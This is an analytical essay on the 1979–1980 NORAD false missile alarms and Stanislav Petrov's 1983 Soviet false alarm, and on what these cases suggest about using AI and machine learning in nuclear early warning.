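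Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to telephone Carter, Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. The National Security Archive dates the calls to 9 November 1979, but the hour and the jump from hundreds to thousands of missiles also fit the false alarm of 3 June 1980.

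### 6 June 1980

NORAD spent the next three days trying to find the fault. Its staff returned the computers to their 3 June configuration to try to reproduce the error, and added software to catch it if it came back. The error recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the software failed to stop it.

SAC's display showed 2,000 land-based missiles. Within seconds, the Pentagon's showed 6 and the one in Maryland showed 2,020. Two minutes after the first display, SAC again ordered its crews to start their engines and the Pentagon convened a missile display conference. NORAD reported 90 seconds later that there was no attack, and the conference ended four minutes after the alarm began. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes, and SAC did not end its alert until minute 17.

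This time officers did not call a threat assessment conference, according to a White House memo written the same day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists one on 6 June in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). That appears to be a mistake, since Hart and Goldwater's list has none on that date either.

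### What exposed the errors

The faulty chip was in a device that turned NORAD's finished analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD's own display received its data by another route and never showed the false attack. NORAD's officers could therefore correctly report that nothing was happening, but they couldn't see the numbers that were alarming the other command posts. The GAO blamed the false alarm on insufficient software checks of outgoing messages.

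Air Force staff told Hart and Goldwater that officers doubted the warning because the sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. According to Brown's memo, sensor readings appeared on the same boards as the computer's output, so officers could see the contradiction without searching for it.

The direct data were incomplete, though, because the Arctic radars reported only to NORAD. When SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles supposedly detected by those radars, its officers could check the satellite feed themselves but had to telephone NORAD to ask about the radars. After 3 June the command posts kept a secure voice line open at all times so that someone could quickly override a false computer warning.

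Comparing displays helped in June 1980 because the chip inserted twos at random into different parts of different messages. It would have helped much less in November 1979, when NORAD's computers sent everyone the same simulated attack. Officers depended on the sensor data that time.

None of these checks required finding the cause, and officers rejected the false numbers long before they could explain them. After the first June alarm, Brzezinski (1980) told Carter in *Missile Warning Incident* that the Pentagon did not yet know what had produced the numbers. Engineers later identified the chip, but in July Brown reported that NORAD could not make it fail again in tests. Carter marked that sentence with an exclamation mark.

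### Did the system work?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly". The electronics had produced errors, but people had recognised them and prevented any irrevocable step. Nobody called a missile attack conference. The senators also defended SAC's decision to start the bombers' engines, because the aircraft would have had only a few minutes to escape a real attack and could easily stand down. Brown was equally confident about the safeguards, although he told Carter that the incidents had further weakened his trust in the computers.

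There is a good case for this reading, because SAC's procedure separated minor precautions, which crews could take on weak evidence, from a retaliatory launch, which needed many more decisions. With only minutes to save its bombers, SAC had to accept that crews would sometimes start the engines in response to a false alarm.

But the absence of a missile attack conference in June is weaker evidence than it seems. NORAD's commander was responsible for judging whether North America was under attack, and his own display was correct throughout. To confirm the attack, he would have had to believe false numbers on other people's screens over the data on his own. So the June alarms didn't test whether he could resist a convincing false display. November 1979 was a better test because the false attack appeared at NORAD itself. The staff there noticed the contradictions in about a minute.

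The outcome also depended on the sensors detecting no launches. Scott Sagan, a political scientist whose work the National Security Archive summarises, argued that officers might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same time or if relations with Moscow had been worse. Brown said there were about 50 to 60 Soviet test launches a year. A test during the false alarm would have put a real launch on the satellite feed, and officers would have had to work out that one missile did not support a report of 200.

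The precautions also carried some risk. When journalists asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own, one official would not assure them that such a "chain reaction" was impossible. There was also a danger of failing to respond properly to a real attack. Brown wanted to make sure that repeated false alarms didn't lead officers to ignore a real warning, and Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have dealt with a real attack that began while they were still tracing stray data.

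Charles Bowsher, who headed the GAO, was less reassured than the senators. In *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* (1985), he told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" and that false events had not stopped. Odom thought the problem went beyond the computers. His *Missile Attack Warning System Deficiencies* (June 1980) called for an outside inquiry. He also wanted forces and command posts that could survive an attack, so that the president could respond at a time of his choosing instead of in "the five or ten minutes provided by NORAD".

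### Podvig's objection

Podvig draws the harsher lesson that having a human in the loop doesn't guarantee much. Officers had satellite and radar data showing that no attack was under way, but still gave a great deal of weight to a display of random numbers. He blames the checklists, which covered what to do when missiles appeared on the screen but not when the screen behaved strangely for unknown reasons. He thinks the Pentagon should not have needed even a missile display conference on either day.

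Hart and Goldwater had raised a similar concern. They thought checklists would be essential under the pressure of a real attack, but they asked, without answering, whether anyone could write one for every possible situation and whether controllers had enough training to balance a checklist against their own judgement.

Podvig's strongest evidence is the threat assessment conference on 3 June and SAC's behaviour on 6 June. The threat assessment conference came after officers had rejected the data, and it led to the launch of an aircraft. By 6 June everyone knew that the system could produce false numbers, but SAC still started its engines and kept its crews in their aircraft for 13 minutes after that day's conference had ended. The rest of his evidence is weaker. SAC's engine starts on 3 June don't show that its officers believed the display, because by design, SAC's procedure required them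 to act before they knew whether a warning was real. A missile display conference was also a reasonable way to compare information.

The response to the alarms suggests that a better checklist can solve part of this problem. Budura lists a new rule under which SAC would not raise its readiness until NORAD reported at least medium confidence or the warning appeared in data SAC received directly from the sensors. Hart and Goldwater describe the change somewhat more loosely, as an instruction to compare the two sources under most conditions. In both accounts, the procedure now included checking NORAD's numbers against the sensor data, so the controller no longer had to decide on the spot whether to trust them. The rule worked only as long as SAC had its own sensor data.

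### If the false display had come from an AI

Podvig then asks readers to imagine that the screen had shown a sophisticated AI's assessment instead of a few numbers. SAC could still have telephoned NORAD, but the call might not have settled anything if NORAD's officers did not know how the system had reached its conclusion.

The lack of an explanation would not by itself make the AI more dangerous than the chip. Nobody could explain the numbers on 3 June either, but officers rejected them because they contradicted the sensors. Officers could reject an AI assessment in the same way if they could still see what each sensor had detected.

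A more important difference is the display's purpose. In 1980 it reported how many missiles the sensors had detected, so if they had detected none, a count of 200 had to be wrong. An AI assessment might also draw on faint signals, past launches and intelligence reports to find patterns that people miss. If it gave a 90% probability of attack while the ordinary satellite display was empty, an officer could not be sure whether the model had made a mistake or had detected a dim launch that the older software had rejected. The officer would still have a reason to doubt the warning, but the empty display would no longer prove it wrong.

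Some of the checks that worked in 1979 and 1980 would be more vulnerable than others to an AI that merges warning data into one assessment. The direct feeds worked only because sensor data was kept separate from the processed display. If the AI's assessment replaced those feeds, rather than appearing alongside them, SAC and the Pentagon would lose the evidence that exposed the November 1979 alarm as false within a minute.

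The telephone calls depended on the same separation, though less directly. NORAD could correct SAC because it was looking at different data. Two officers looking at the same merged assessment could confirm only that they were seeing the same thing. A call to a radar site would still be useful if the operators there could see the radar's own detections before the AI had processed them.

The displays disagreed largely because the chip corrupted messages after the analysis was complete, and did so differently for each recipient. A mistake in an AI model would normally occur before the system sent anything out. Every command post would then receive the same false warning, as happened in November 1979, and comparing screens would not reveal the error.

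Separate processing at each post could offer some protection, because a disagreement between posts can reveal that one of the programs is wrong. Bowsher told Congress that in 1985 NORAD's computers and those at the other three posts did not process data identically, so they could reach different assessments from the same information. The Air Force had recognised this as a problem in 1980 and had resolved about half of the differences, with good reason, since officers in a crisis could waste time on a disagreement caused only by mismatched software. Giving every post the same AI model would prevent that confusion but would also remove a way to detect errors.

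The strange numbers also exposed the faulty chip. SAC's count went from 2 missiles to 200, disappeared, and came back as 2,020 missiles of another type. An AI might well have done better than the equipment of 1980, because even simple software could flag a large attack that vanishes within minutes. But the AI's own false alarms could look much more like a real attack, because a system built to produce a coherent picture would be unlikely to report 220 missiles that had landed without exploding. Its mistakes would therefore be harder to spot.

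The division of responsibility between the command posts mattered too. In June the false numbers appeared at SAC, which controlled the bombers, while NORAD, which had to judge the threat, had a correct display. Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of assessing an attack separate from the job of responding to it. They met nobody who disagreed, but noted that the question had received little formal study. A single AI system that assessed the attack and also recommended a response would combine the two jobs in software, even if different officers were still formally responsible for each.

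NORAD's technical repairs would provide little protection against a mistaken assessment by an AI system. Its engineers added an error-detecting code to outgoing messages, changed the format of test messages so that they no longer resembled attack warnings, and installed a screen that showed NORAD what the other posts were receiving. These measures can reveal that a message has changed between the computer and the reader. If an AI system mistakenly identified an attack, its message would arrive unaltered and pass all of these checks.

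## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from NORAD's computers, and officers rejected them because the satellites and radars had detected nothing. The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to dismiss because it began with a sensor. A satellite detected real infrared light, software classified it as American missile launches, and the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors.

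The evidence for this alarm is thinner than for the American ones. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) points out that almost no Soviet documents on such incidents are public. Most of what we know comes from memoirs and from interviews that Petrov gave many years later.

### How sunlight resembled a missile

Petrov worked at Serpukhov-15, the control centre south of Moscow for a satellite system called Oko ("eye"). The military had accepted Oko for service only in December 1982. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) reports that Soviet radars could give leaders perhaps 15 minutes' warning of an attack, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30.

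The satellites took turns watching the American missile fields at a shallow angle across the edge of the Earth. Sunlight reflecting off the ground or low clouds therefore had to pass through a lot of air, which absorbs infrared, before reaching them. The designers expected this to remove most of the natural background.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite on watch was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight toward the satellite like mirrors. Because the clouds were high, there was also less air above them to absorb the light. As different clouds caught the sun, the system reported one launch after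 another.

Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess because it assumes high clouds over Malmstrom, but it fits the other evidence. A high-level Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting. Petrov, interviewed for *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War* (Shuster, 2017), compared the reflection to a child playing with a vanity mirror and said it had taken six months to find the cause.

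The following year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic. This gave it views of the missile fields from two very different angles, at least one of which would always be free of reflections. Both satellites measured infrared, so this was stereo coverage and not dual phenomenology, but it dealt with this particular error without relying on a sceptical officer.

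### What Petrov could see

A siren sounded and a large red screen showed the word "launch". Petrov told BBC News (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that a second launch appeared a minute later, followed by a third, fourth and fifth, and that the alert then changed to "missile strike". The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". His crew checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction.

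Accounts differ on what the other sources showed. GBH's *The unsung Soviet officer who averted nuclear war* (2017) reports that data from additional satellites seemed to confirm the strike. Chatham House, a London research institute, gives the same account in its case study. This is puzzling because a satellite in a different position should not have caught the same reflection. Neither account explains how it could have happened.

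The visual evidence matters more. Operators at Serpukhov-15 could check the computer's assessment against the picture from the satellite's sensors. Podvig writes that this check did not confirm the launches, and Petrov told BBC News that a group of operators had reported seeing no missiles. But Chatham House writes that poor weather prevented visual verification. Both accounts may describe the same picture, with no missiles visible, but they differ on whether the view was clear enough for that to count as evidence.

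If the satellite picture was clear enough, the check that worked in 1983 was simpler than dual phenomenology, which means confirming a warning with sensors that rely on different physics. The picture came from the same satellites as the alarm, but it let people examine the sensor's output before the software had classified it.

Chatham House lists the lack of radar data among Petrov's reasons for doubt. But he made up his mind within about five minutes, and Soviet radars would not have detected incoming warheads until roughly halfway through their flight. An empty radar screen at that point therefore gave almost no evidence of whether the attack was real.

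### What he told his superiors

Small Wars Journal's *Command and Control and AI, Oh My!* (2025) tells a popular version of the story in which Petrov kept the alarm to himself. BBC News gives two versions, first saying that he decided not to report the launches and later that he called the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a system malfunction.

The second version is much better supported. Petrov told Shuster that he had informed his commanders the alarm was false, and Podvig's reconstruction agrees. The two versions may have merged because Petrov reported a false alarm rather than an attack, which makes both true in a sense.

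Petrov probably could not have hidden the alarm anyway. Podvig concludes that the computer sent it automatically to the command post of the early-warning army, which ran the satellites and radars, and apparently on to the General Staff. Forden and colleagues had earlier thought this possible because Petrov remembered people calling him for more information. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, a list on GlobalSecurity.org, no false warning went out to the command posts that would normally be notified, but the list cites no source for this. The statement could still be partly right if it refers to a formal warning from the whole early-warning system rather than an alarm from its satellite section.

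Petrov therefore didn't stop a message. He sent a second one that contradicted the first.

Whether he broke the rules is less clear. Forden and colleagues say his centre's job was to validate satellite warnings, which would make reporting a false alarm part of his duty. But BBC News reports that the protocol required him to base his decision on the computer readouts, with the visual operators serving only as support. On that account, he departed from the protocol by giving the operators' evidence so much weight.

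The reprimand came a few days later. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, writes that it was for not following protocol, but Petrov said it was for mistakes in the logbook. His is the only first-hand account, so the logbook is the more likely official reason. The motive may have been different. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat, and he said in 2004 that rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's designers, who included prominent academicians.

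### His reasons for doubt

Petrov gave several reasons over the years. The table separates the facts in each one from the judgement needed to use them.

| Reason for doubt | Facts that software could hold | Judgement that Petrov added |
|---|---|---|
| The attack consisted of only five missiles, apparently from one base | The number of missiles and where they came from | The United States would start a nuclear war only with a massive strike |
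| A surprise attack was unlikely | Reports on American forces and diplomacy | American leaders did not want war, despite the tension |
| The system was new and had known flaws | Its age, faults and past false alarms | A clean equipment check did not rule out an unknown fault |
| The reliability rating was suspiciously high | How often signals pass every test in similar lighting | A perfect score could itself be a sign of error |
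| The visual check did not confirm a launch | The picture and the quality of the view | The picture deserved more weight than the computer's verdict |
| He had a gut feeling and refused to cause a war | None | Wrongly confirming an attack would be worse than wrongly dismissing one |

Only the first two reasons required a judgement about the adversary, while the next three were about the machine. Petrov told BBC News that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system reported it, and he doubted that a signal could have passed them all under the circumstances. He could question the "highest" rating because he knew how the computer produced it. According to Chatham House, he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer.

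Chatham House suggests that programmers could build factors such as the number of missiles into warning software, though they could not anticipate every situation. Counting missiles is easy, but the count is useful only alongside an estimate of how a real attack would begin. In the earlier example of a crisis, a satellite alarm alone raised the probability of an attack to 49.7%. If half of all false alarms show five missiles or fewer, but only one real attack in a hundred would begin with so few, then a count in that range has a likelihood ratio of 0.01 / 0.5 = 0.02 and lowers the probability of an attack to about 2%.

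If instead one attack in four would start with a few missiles aimed at the leadership, the likelihood ratio rises to 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5, and the probability falls only to about 33%. This assumption would not have seemed absurd in Moscow, where Yuri Andropov, the Soviet leader, had feared an American first strike for years. As head of the KGB, he had ordered a large intelligence operation to look for signs of one. Software can do the arithmetic, but someone has to choose between one in a hundred and one in four, with no past nuclear missile attacks to learn from.

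Petrov told both BBC News and Shuster that he had put the odds of a real attack at about 50-50. If he remembered correctly, he was still undecided after weighing the evidence. The last reason he gave was that he did not want to be responsible for starting a third world war. That reason concerns the consequences of a mistake, not whether missiles were coming. It can still be a good reason for a decision, but Petrov then firmly reported a malfunction to his superiors while thinking there was an even chance that he was wrong.

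### Would Soviet leaders have launched?

According to BBC News, the Soviet Union would almost certainly have retaliated if Petrov had confirmed the attack. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, also believed that the Soviet leadership would have retaliated. The alarm came less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and relations with Washington were extremely poor.

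Podvig has disputed this account since at least 2019. He agrees that Petrov made the right call under great stress, but does not agree that the call alone prevented a nuclear war. His main argument is that Soviet forces were not waiting to launch on warning. In the late 1960s, a dispute between missile designers led the government to set up a commission on nuclear strategy, which recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating with whatever survived. Planners considered launch on warning and rejected it, partly because American missiles were not yet accurate enough to destroy most of the Soviet force in its silos. Geography was another obstacle because the Soviet Union had no radars far beyond its borders, and waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning used up the time the satellites had gained.

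The launch procedure reflected this choice. In peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the General Staff validated an alarm, it would contact the political and military leaders, who could issue a "preliminary command" that made it possible to transmit a launch order. The General Staff would then wait for positive confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even then, the leaders could decide not to respond. In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union began preparing for launches during an attack, but these too would have come after the first explosions.

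Petrov also had several levels of command above him. The early-warning army passed its assessment to the Air Defence Forces, which reported to the General Staff. Alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site ran a training simulation for a visiting official without telling his superiors, and a false Chinese missile attack appeared at every higher command centre. The army's command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the missiles were supposed to land. Nobody started the launch procedure then, or in March 1979, when a computer treated a calibration trajectory as a real American missile.

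Podvig found no evidence that the higher command centres were ready to accept the 1983 alarm as genuine. He thinks they would probably have recognised it as false even without Petrov's report, and that the most serious step available on a warning alone was the preliminary command.

Other sources describe Soviet policy differently. *Strategic Command and Control*, a Federation of American Scientists page, describes launch on warning as the principle behind the whole Soviet command system. Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) lists it as one of three types of strike that emerged during the Cold War. Translation may explain part of the disagreement. English-language writers often translate the Russian term *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar* as "launch on warning", but Gennady Khromov, a former Soviet defence official whom Podvig interviewed, used the term for a strike ordered after the first warheads had exploded.

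Translation can't explain all of it, because Carnegie Moscow Center clearly means a decision based on early-warning data. Podvig accepts that the Soviet system technically allowed such a launch, so the disagreement is over whether the leaders would have used that option. Podvig's account is more convincing because he explains what each command centre could do and why planners had rejected the alternative. To retaliate before any explosion, the leaders would have had to abandon their normal procedure over five missiles that only the satellites had detected. Blair's fear that they would have panicked cannot be ruled out, but it is a prediction about how frightened people would act rather than a description of how the system worked.

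There are also reasons to doubt Podvig's confidence in the higher command centres. In 1978, they took most of a missile's flight time to cancel an alarm that their own side had caused. In 1983, Petrov's report was part of the information they used, so nobody can know how they would have managed without it.

The same alarm could be more dangerous today. Russia's 2020 nuclear doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable data" that ballistic missiles have been launched against Russia or its allies, and the 2024 version extends this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that launch on warning has become Russia's preferred option, because the geography has not changed, but he is sure that moving towards it would make false alarms more dangerous.

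### What analysts take from the case

The incident now appears in many arguments about military AI. *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare*, a 2017 article from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), warns that an officer who simply trusted the system might have brought about "worldwide thermonuclear war". It also argues more broadly that errors in complex warning systems are probably inevitable. The broader argument holds even if Podvig is right about Soviet procedure, but the claim about war is then much weaker.

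Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, use Petrov as an example of someone who resisted automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. They note that the siren and flashing screen could have made this bias worse. They contrast him with the operators of the American Patriot air defence system, who shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Those operators had the final say over firing but trusted an incorrect signal, and Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". These cases suggest that giving a person authority over a machine creates an opportunity to catch its errors, but whether the person does so depends on training, culture and the information available.

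Christopher Heatherly, a retired US Army officer, goes further in Small Wars Journal, proposing a "Petrov's law" under which the final decision to take or preserve life must rest on the human ability to reason, empathise and understand consequences. To show why it is needed, he imagines a scenario in which an AI receives the same false data in 1983, judges the attack real and passes the warning to a General Staff too remote to recognise the mistake, leading to nuclear war.

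Most of that scenario happened. The Oko software classified the attack as real and apparently passed the alarm up the chain without waiting for Petrov. Unlike in the scenario, a person close to the sensors then sent a correction. Heatherly's law would not protect Petrov's role, because he never had the final decision. A government could replace everyone at Serpukhov-15 with software, leave the launch decision to its president and still comply. To preserve what Petrov did, a rule would have to require someone near the sensors who can inspect the data and tell the leadership if the machine is wrong.

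Heatherly makes a stronger argument that if superiors don't support officers who disagree with an AI, people will end up rubber-stamping the machine's percentages. Petrov's experience gives this some support, since his assessment was correct and the official response he remembered was a reprimand.

Messmer, a researcher at Chatham House, uses the case to raise a problem with neural networks, the pattern-learning software behind most current AI. It is hard to tell how they produce their outputs, so people may not have enough information or time to challenge a false alarm. She also thinks AI could reduce the danger if it gave leaders more time.

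Like the American officers in 1980, Petrov rejected the alarm without knowing its cause. The reported attack looked strategically odd, and the sensor picture did not support it. An officer could doubt a neural network's warning for the same two reasons if the display still showed the missile count and the sensor picture. But Petrov was also suspicious because he knew about the system's 28 or 29 checks. A neural network may have no such checks, so an officer would find it harder to recognise a very high confidence score as strange.

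### How far one case can go

We cannot infer from Petrov's success how often officers would reject a false alarm. Even if only one officer in twenty would have done so, the outcome we observed would have had a 5% chance of happening. People also remember the case because an individual made a dramatic decision. They would be less likely to remember a night when the duty officer believed the computer and someone two levels higher corrected him.

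Petrov thought his scepticism was unusual. He told BBC News that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education and that his colleagues, as professional soldiers, would have raised the alarm. According to Chatham House, he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. But an episode from the mid-1970s suggests that scepticism was fairly common. A technical fault sent the command centres of the Soviet missile forces an automatic order to go on combat alert. Only one of about thirty centres obeyed, and the others recognised the order as a mistake. Because they were responding to a strange order rather than a satellite warning, the episode doesn't show how often officers would have doubted a satellite warning. Experiments on how often people override machine advice are more useful for estimating that.

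An officer who readily doubts alarms may also dismiss a real attack. Petrov's reasoning about five missiles would have been wrong if the United States had launched a small strike to kill the Soviet leadership, and he admitted that he was never certain. The Soviet arrangements made such an error less dangerous, because radar data could have revealed the mistake several minutes later and the forces were preparing to retaliate after the first explosions in any case. Under a policy of launch on warning, an officer who wrongly dismissed an attack could deprive the leaders of their chance to launch before the warheads arrived. The case therefore does not support a general rule that officers should distrust their screens, since the danger of doubting a warning depends on the system.

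In his 2023 reconstruction, *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig argues that an operator who cannot conclude that "nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles" will not be much help. Operators can learn that kind of strategic common sense, and it doesn't depend on how the warning software works.

Petrov's distrust of the system is harder to reproduce. He had helped install it, he knew it had entered service with flaws, and twelve of its satellites had already failed. Podvig thinks this unreliability helped reduce the danger, because Soviet operators expected malfunctions and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly.

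A more reliable system would deprive most officers of that experience. If an AI model produced one false alarm in ten years, it would be a great improvement on Oko, but most officers would finish a posting without seeing it fail, and they would have every reason to believe the next warning. If that warning was false, they would have to doubt a machine that had always been right in their experience, in a few minutes and possibly during a crisis. Simulated failures in training could help if the trainers thought of the right ones, but nobody at Serpukhov-15 seems to have trained for sunlight reflecting off high clouds at the equinox.

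## Proposals to use machine learning to catch false alarms

Supporters of AI in missile warning want software to check every alarm for ordinary causes, such as the faulty chip that set off false alarms in 1980 or the sunlight that did so in 1983. Software that recognised those causes could have alerted the officers on duty within seconds. It would run the same checks at any hour, whoever was on duty, and officers wouldn't need Petrov's knowledge of the system to benefit from them.

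The amount of data strengthens the case for machine learning. *Inaugural "Fight Tonight" Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* (Sodders, 2023) reports that US Space Force personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, about one every seven minutes. There are some 1,200 false alarms for every real event. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear policy at the State Department and on AI at the White House, calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" "profoundly wrong". He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning but wants to keep it out of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

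### Three ways to test a warning

Agahi lists three jobs that software could do: filter out false tracks, compare infrared signatures and spot faulty sensors.

Track filtering relies mainly on how an object moves. A satellite's sensor records bright spots in a series of images, and software links the spots that seem to belong to one object into a track. It then calculates the object's speed, shape and altitude. A model trained on earlier tracks labelled real or false uses these measurements to score how likely the track is to be a real missile. A long-range missile speeds up and climbs far above the clouds within two minutes. A forest fire stays in place and a jet flies roughly level, so both should score low.

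Signature comparison relies on changes in the source's brightness. A rocket's plume changes as the missile climbs into thinner air, and it usually dims briefly when one stage burns out and the next ignites. Software can correct the brightness for distance and viewing angle, plot it against time and compare the curve with those of known launches. A close match supports the warning and may identify the type of missile. A poor match is harder to interpret, because the source could be a reflection or a type of missile nobody has seen fly.

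Fault detection examines the equipment instead of the target. A model learns the normal range of a sensor's temperature, background noise and messages, then flags anything unusual. For example, if one element of the detector lights up wherever the telescope points, the fault is probably in that element. Agahi considers fault detection especially useful because technical failures caused several past false alarms. But a fault doesn't rule out an attack, since an enemy might have damaged the sensor. Officers who discover a fault should return to their estimate of the odds of an attack from before the alarm, not go below it.

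### The Space Force's false-track software

The Space Force has already paid for software to filter out false missile tracks. A team led by Anita McCorvey at Space Systems Command, which buys the service's equipment, won $3 million for the idea in an internal competition in 2022. Northrop Grumman then developed the software for the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the satellites that followed the Defense Support Program. Sodders reports that in a study of more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the software could remove 80% of the false ones without discarding any real events. Reim's *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%* gives the same figure for the SBIRS satellites in geosynchronous orbit, while Northrop Grumman's *Ground Systems* gives 70%.

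At the rates Sodders reports, an 80% cut would leave operators with about 1,300 false tracks a month instead of 6,500. That would save a lot of work, but operators would still see about 240 false tracks for every real event.

The study's result for real events may rest on too few cases to be reassuring. If its 100,000 tracks had the usual mix, only about 83 were real. A filter that passed all 83 could still be missing up to one real event in 28, at the 95% confidence level. The team may have included more real launches to get a better estimate, but the published figures don't give the number.

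The 80% figure also covers all false tracks, most of which operators dismiss every day. The dangerous ones are the few that pass routine checks, like those caused by sunlight in 1983. A filter could remove 80% of all false tracks without removing any of the dangerous ones.

The Space Force expected to accept the software for operational use by March 2025, but neither the service nor the company appears to have announced that this happened. A larger project called FORGE has been replacing the ground system that processes the satellites' data. Space Operations Command (2025) announced that a warning squadron in Colorado had accepted FORGE's new data-processing software on 23 September 2025. Space Systems Command credits that software to another company, SciTec, and does not mention the false-track filter. Sodders writes in *Sense, Make Sense, Win* that FORGE should support the main round-the-clock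 warning mission by early 2027.

SciTec (2025) states that its software uses AI "throughout the stack", meaning at every stage of processing, and that this makes the system more sensitive to faint missiles. But John Stengel, a Northrop Grumman director, told C4ISRNET in January 2024 that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks. Using AI to detect fainter missiles may therefore increase the need for AI to filter out false tracks.

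### An adviser that argues for restraint

A track filter works early, before anyone believes there is an attack. *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control* (Sankaran 2019), an article in the online magazine War on the Rocks, proposed a tool for later, when leaders already fear an attack. The article distinguishes the stress of having too much information and too little time from the stress of possibly causing mass death by mistake. The existing warning system reduces the first kind of stress by giving leaders a finished assessment, but this can leave them, in the physicist Richard Garwin's words, "simply to endorse the claim of the sensors".

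Sankaran's algorithm would look for evidence that an alert was false and present it to leaders to encourage restraint. Engineers would train it on past false alerts and warning-system failures. It would also test the alert from non-technical perspectives, although the article does not explain how.

One of Sankaran's two examples doesn't fit the proposal well. In 1983, during a NATO exercise called Able Archer that simulated nuclear war, parts of the Soviet armed forces moved to an unusual level of alert. Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, recommended that American forces not raise their own readiness in response. A presidential advisory board later called this "a fortuitous, if ill-informed, decision". The Soviet alert was real, so an algorithm looking for signs of a false alert should have found none, even though restraint was the right choice. Perroots needed advice on how an adversary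 might react, which is much harder to learn from records of broken equipment.

General-purpose language models, which were not yet in wide use when Sankaran was writing, make the idea more practical. Officers could use one to search maintenance logs, exercise schedules and satellite positions for a possible cause that appears in no record of past alarms. They would still have to check the result. They could quickly check whether a test was running on the warning computer, but not whether a new theory about clouds was correct.

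### Would these tools have worked in 1983 and 1980?

Track filtering might have identified the sunlight reflections behind the 1983 false alarm, because a reflection stays at the height of the cloud while a missile climbs. But by Petrov's account, the Soviet software already ran 28 or 29 checks on each target, and the reflections passed them. A new filter would have needed to make better use of the same measurements. Signature comparison might have done better if the satellite had measured infrared at several wavelengths, because hot exhaust emits much of its infrared at particular wavelengths, while reflected sunlight is spread more evenly.

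Training data would have been a problem for both. Engineers would have needed recordings of real American launches and of sunlight reflecting off high clouds, seen from the same angle. The United States tested its land-based missiles mainly from California and Florida, so the Soviet Union had little chance to record a launch from the silos in Montana. Oko became operational in December 1982, so September 1983 was its first autumn equinox in service. Its earlier test flights may have recorded similar reflections, but someone would have had to recognise and label them.

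A simple calculation could have worked without any training data. The positions of the sun and the satellite are predictable years ahead, so a program could have marked the times when clouds over Montana might reflect sunlight into the sensor, but only if the designers had thought of this problem. A model that flags unfamiliar conditions would not have needed that foresight. It could have shown Petrov that the light was unlike anything in its records, though not that the light was reflected sunlight. That would have been a good reason to distrust the "highest" reliability rating.

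In June 1980 there was no track or plume to analyse, so machine learning could have helped only by detecting the fault. A model trained on NORAD's routine test messages, which always reported zero missiles, would have flagged the first digit 2 that the faulty chip inserted in the count. But it would also have flagged the first missile of a real attack. To tell a fault from an attack, it would have needed examples of how the count changes during an attack, which could only have come from exercises and simulations. It might have learned from these that the count in a real attack does not jump about as SAC's did.

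Here too, a simpler program would have been enough. It could have compared the number of missiles on the display with the number the sensors had detected, and sounded an alert when they differed. The program would have had to read the message after it passed through the chip, because the message was correct until then. Even a check designed for a known fault can fail, as NORAD's did on 6 June.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin (2025), who studies security and technology at Stanford University, argues that the alarm of November 1979 is a harder case. He thinks an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the simulated attack for a real one. A realistic simulation contains the sensor data that a real attack would produce, so only someone who looked beyond that data could recognise the mistake. This argument applies to an AI that received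 its data through the same NORAD computer. An AI connected directly to the satellites and radars would have had the data that officers saw, within about a minute, contradicted the alarm.

### Training without a real attack

The lack of wartime data was central to a January 2025 debate held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, on whether the United States should rely more on AI to enhance decision-making in NC3. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro, a space and defence consultant, argued for relying more on AI, and Paul Scharre argued against it.

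Mineiro said that missile-warning systems already use AI to process signals and analyse data. She wanted computers to classify objects and calculate flight paths faster so that the president would have more time to think. She ruled out giving automated systems any authority to launch, and did not want generative AI, which writes text and plans, to develop the response.

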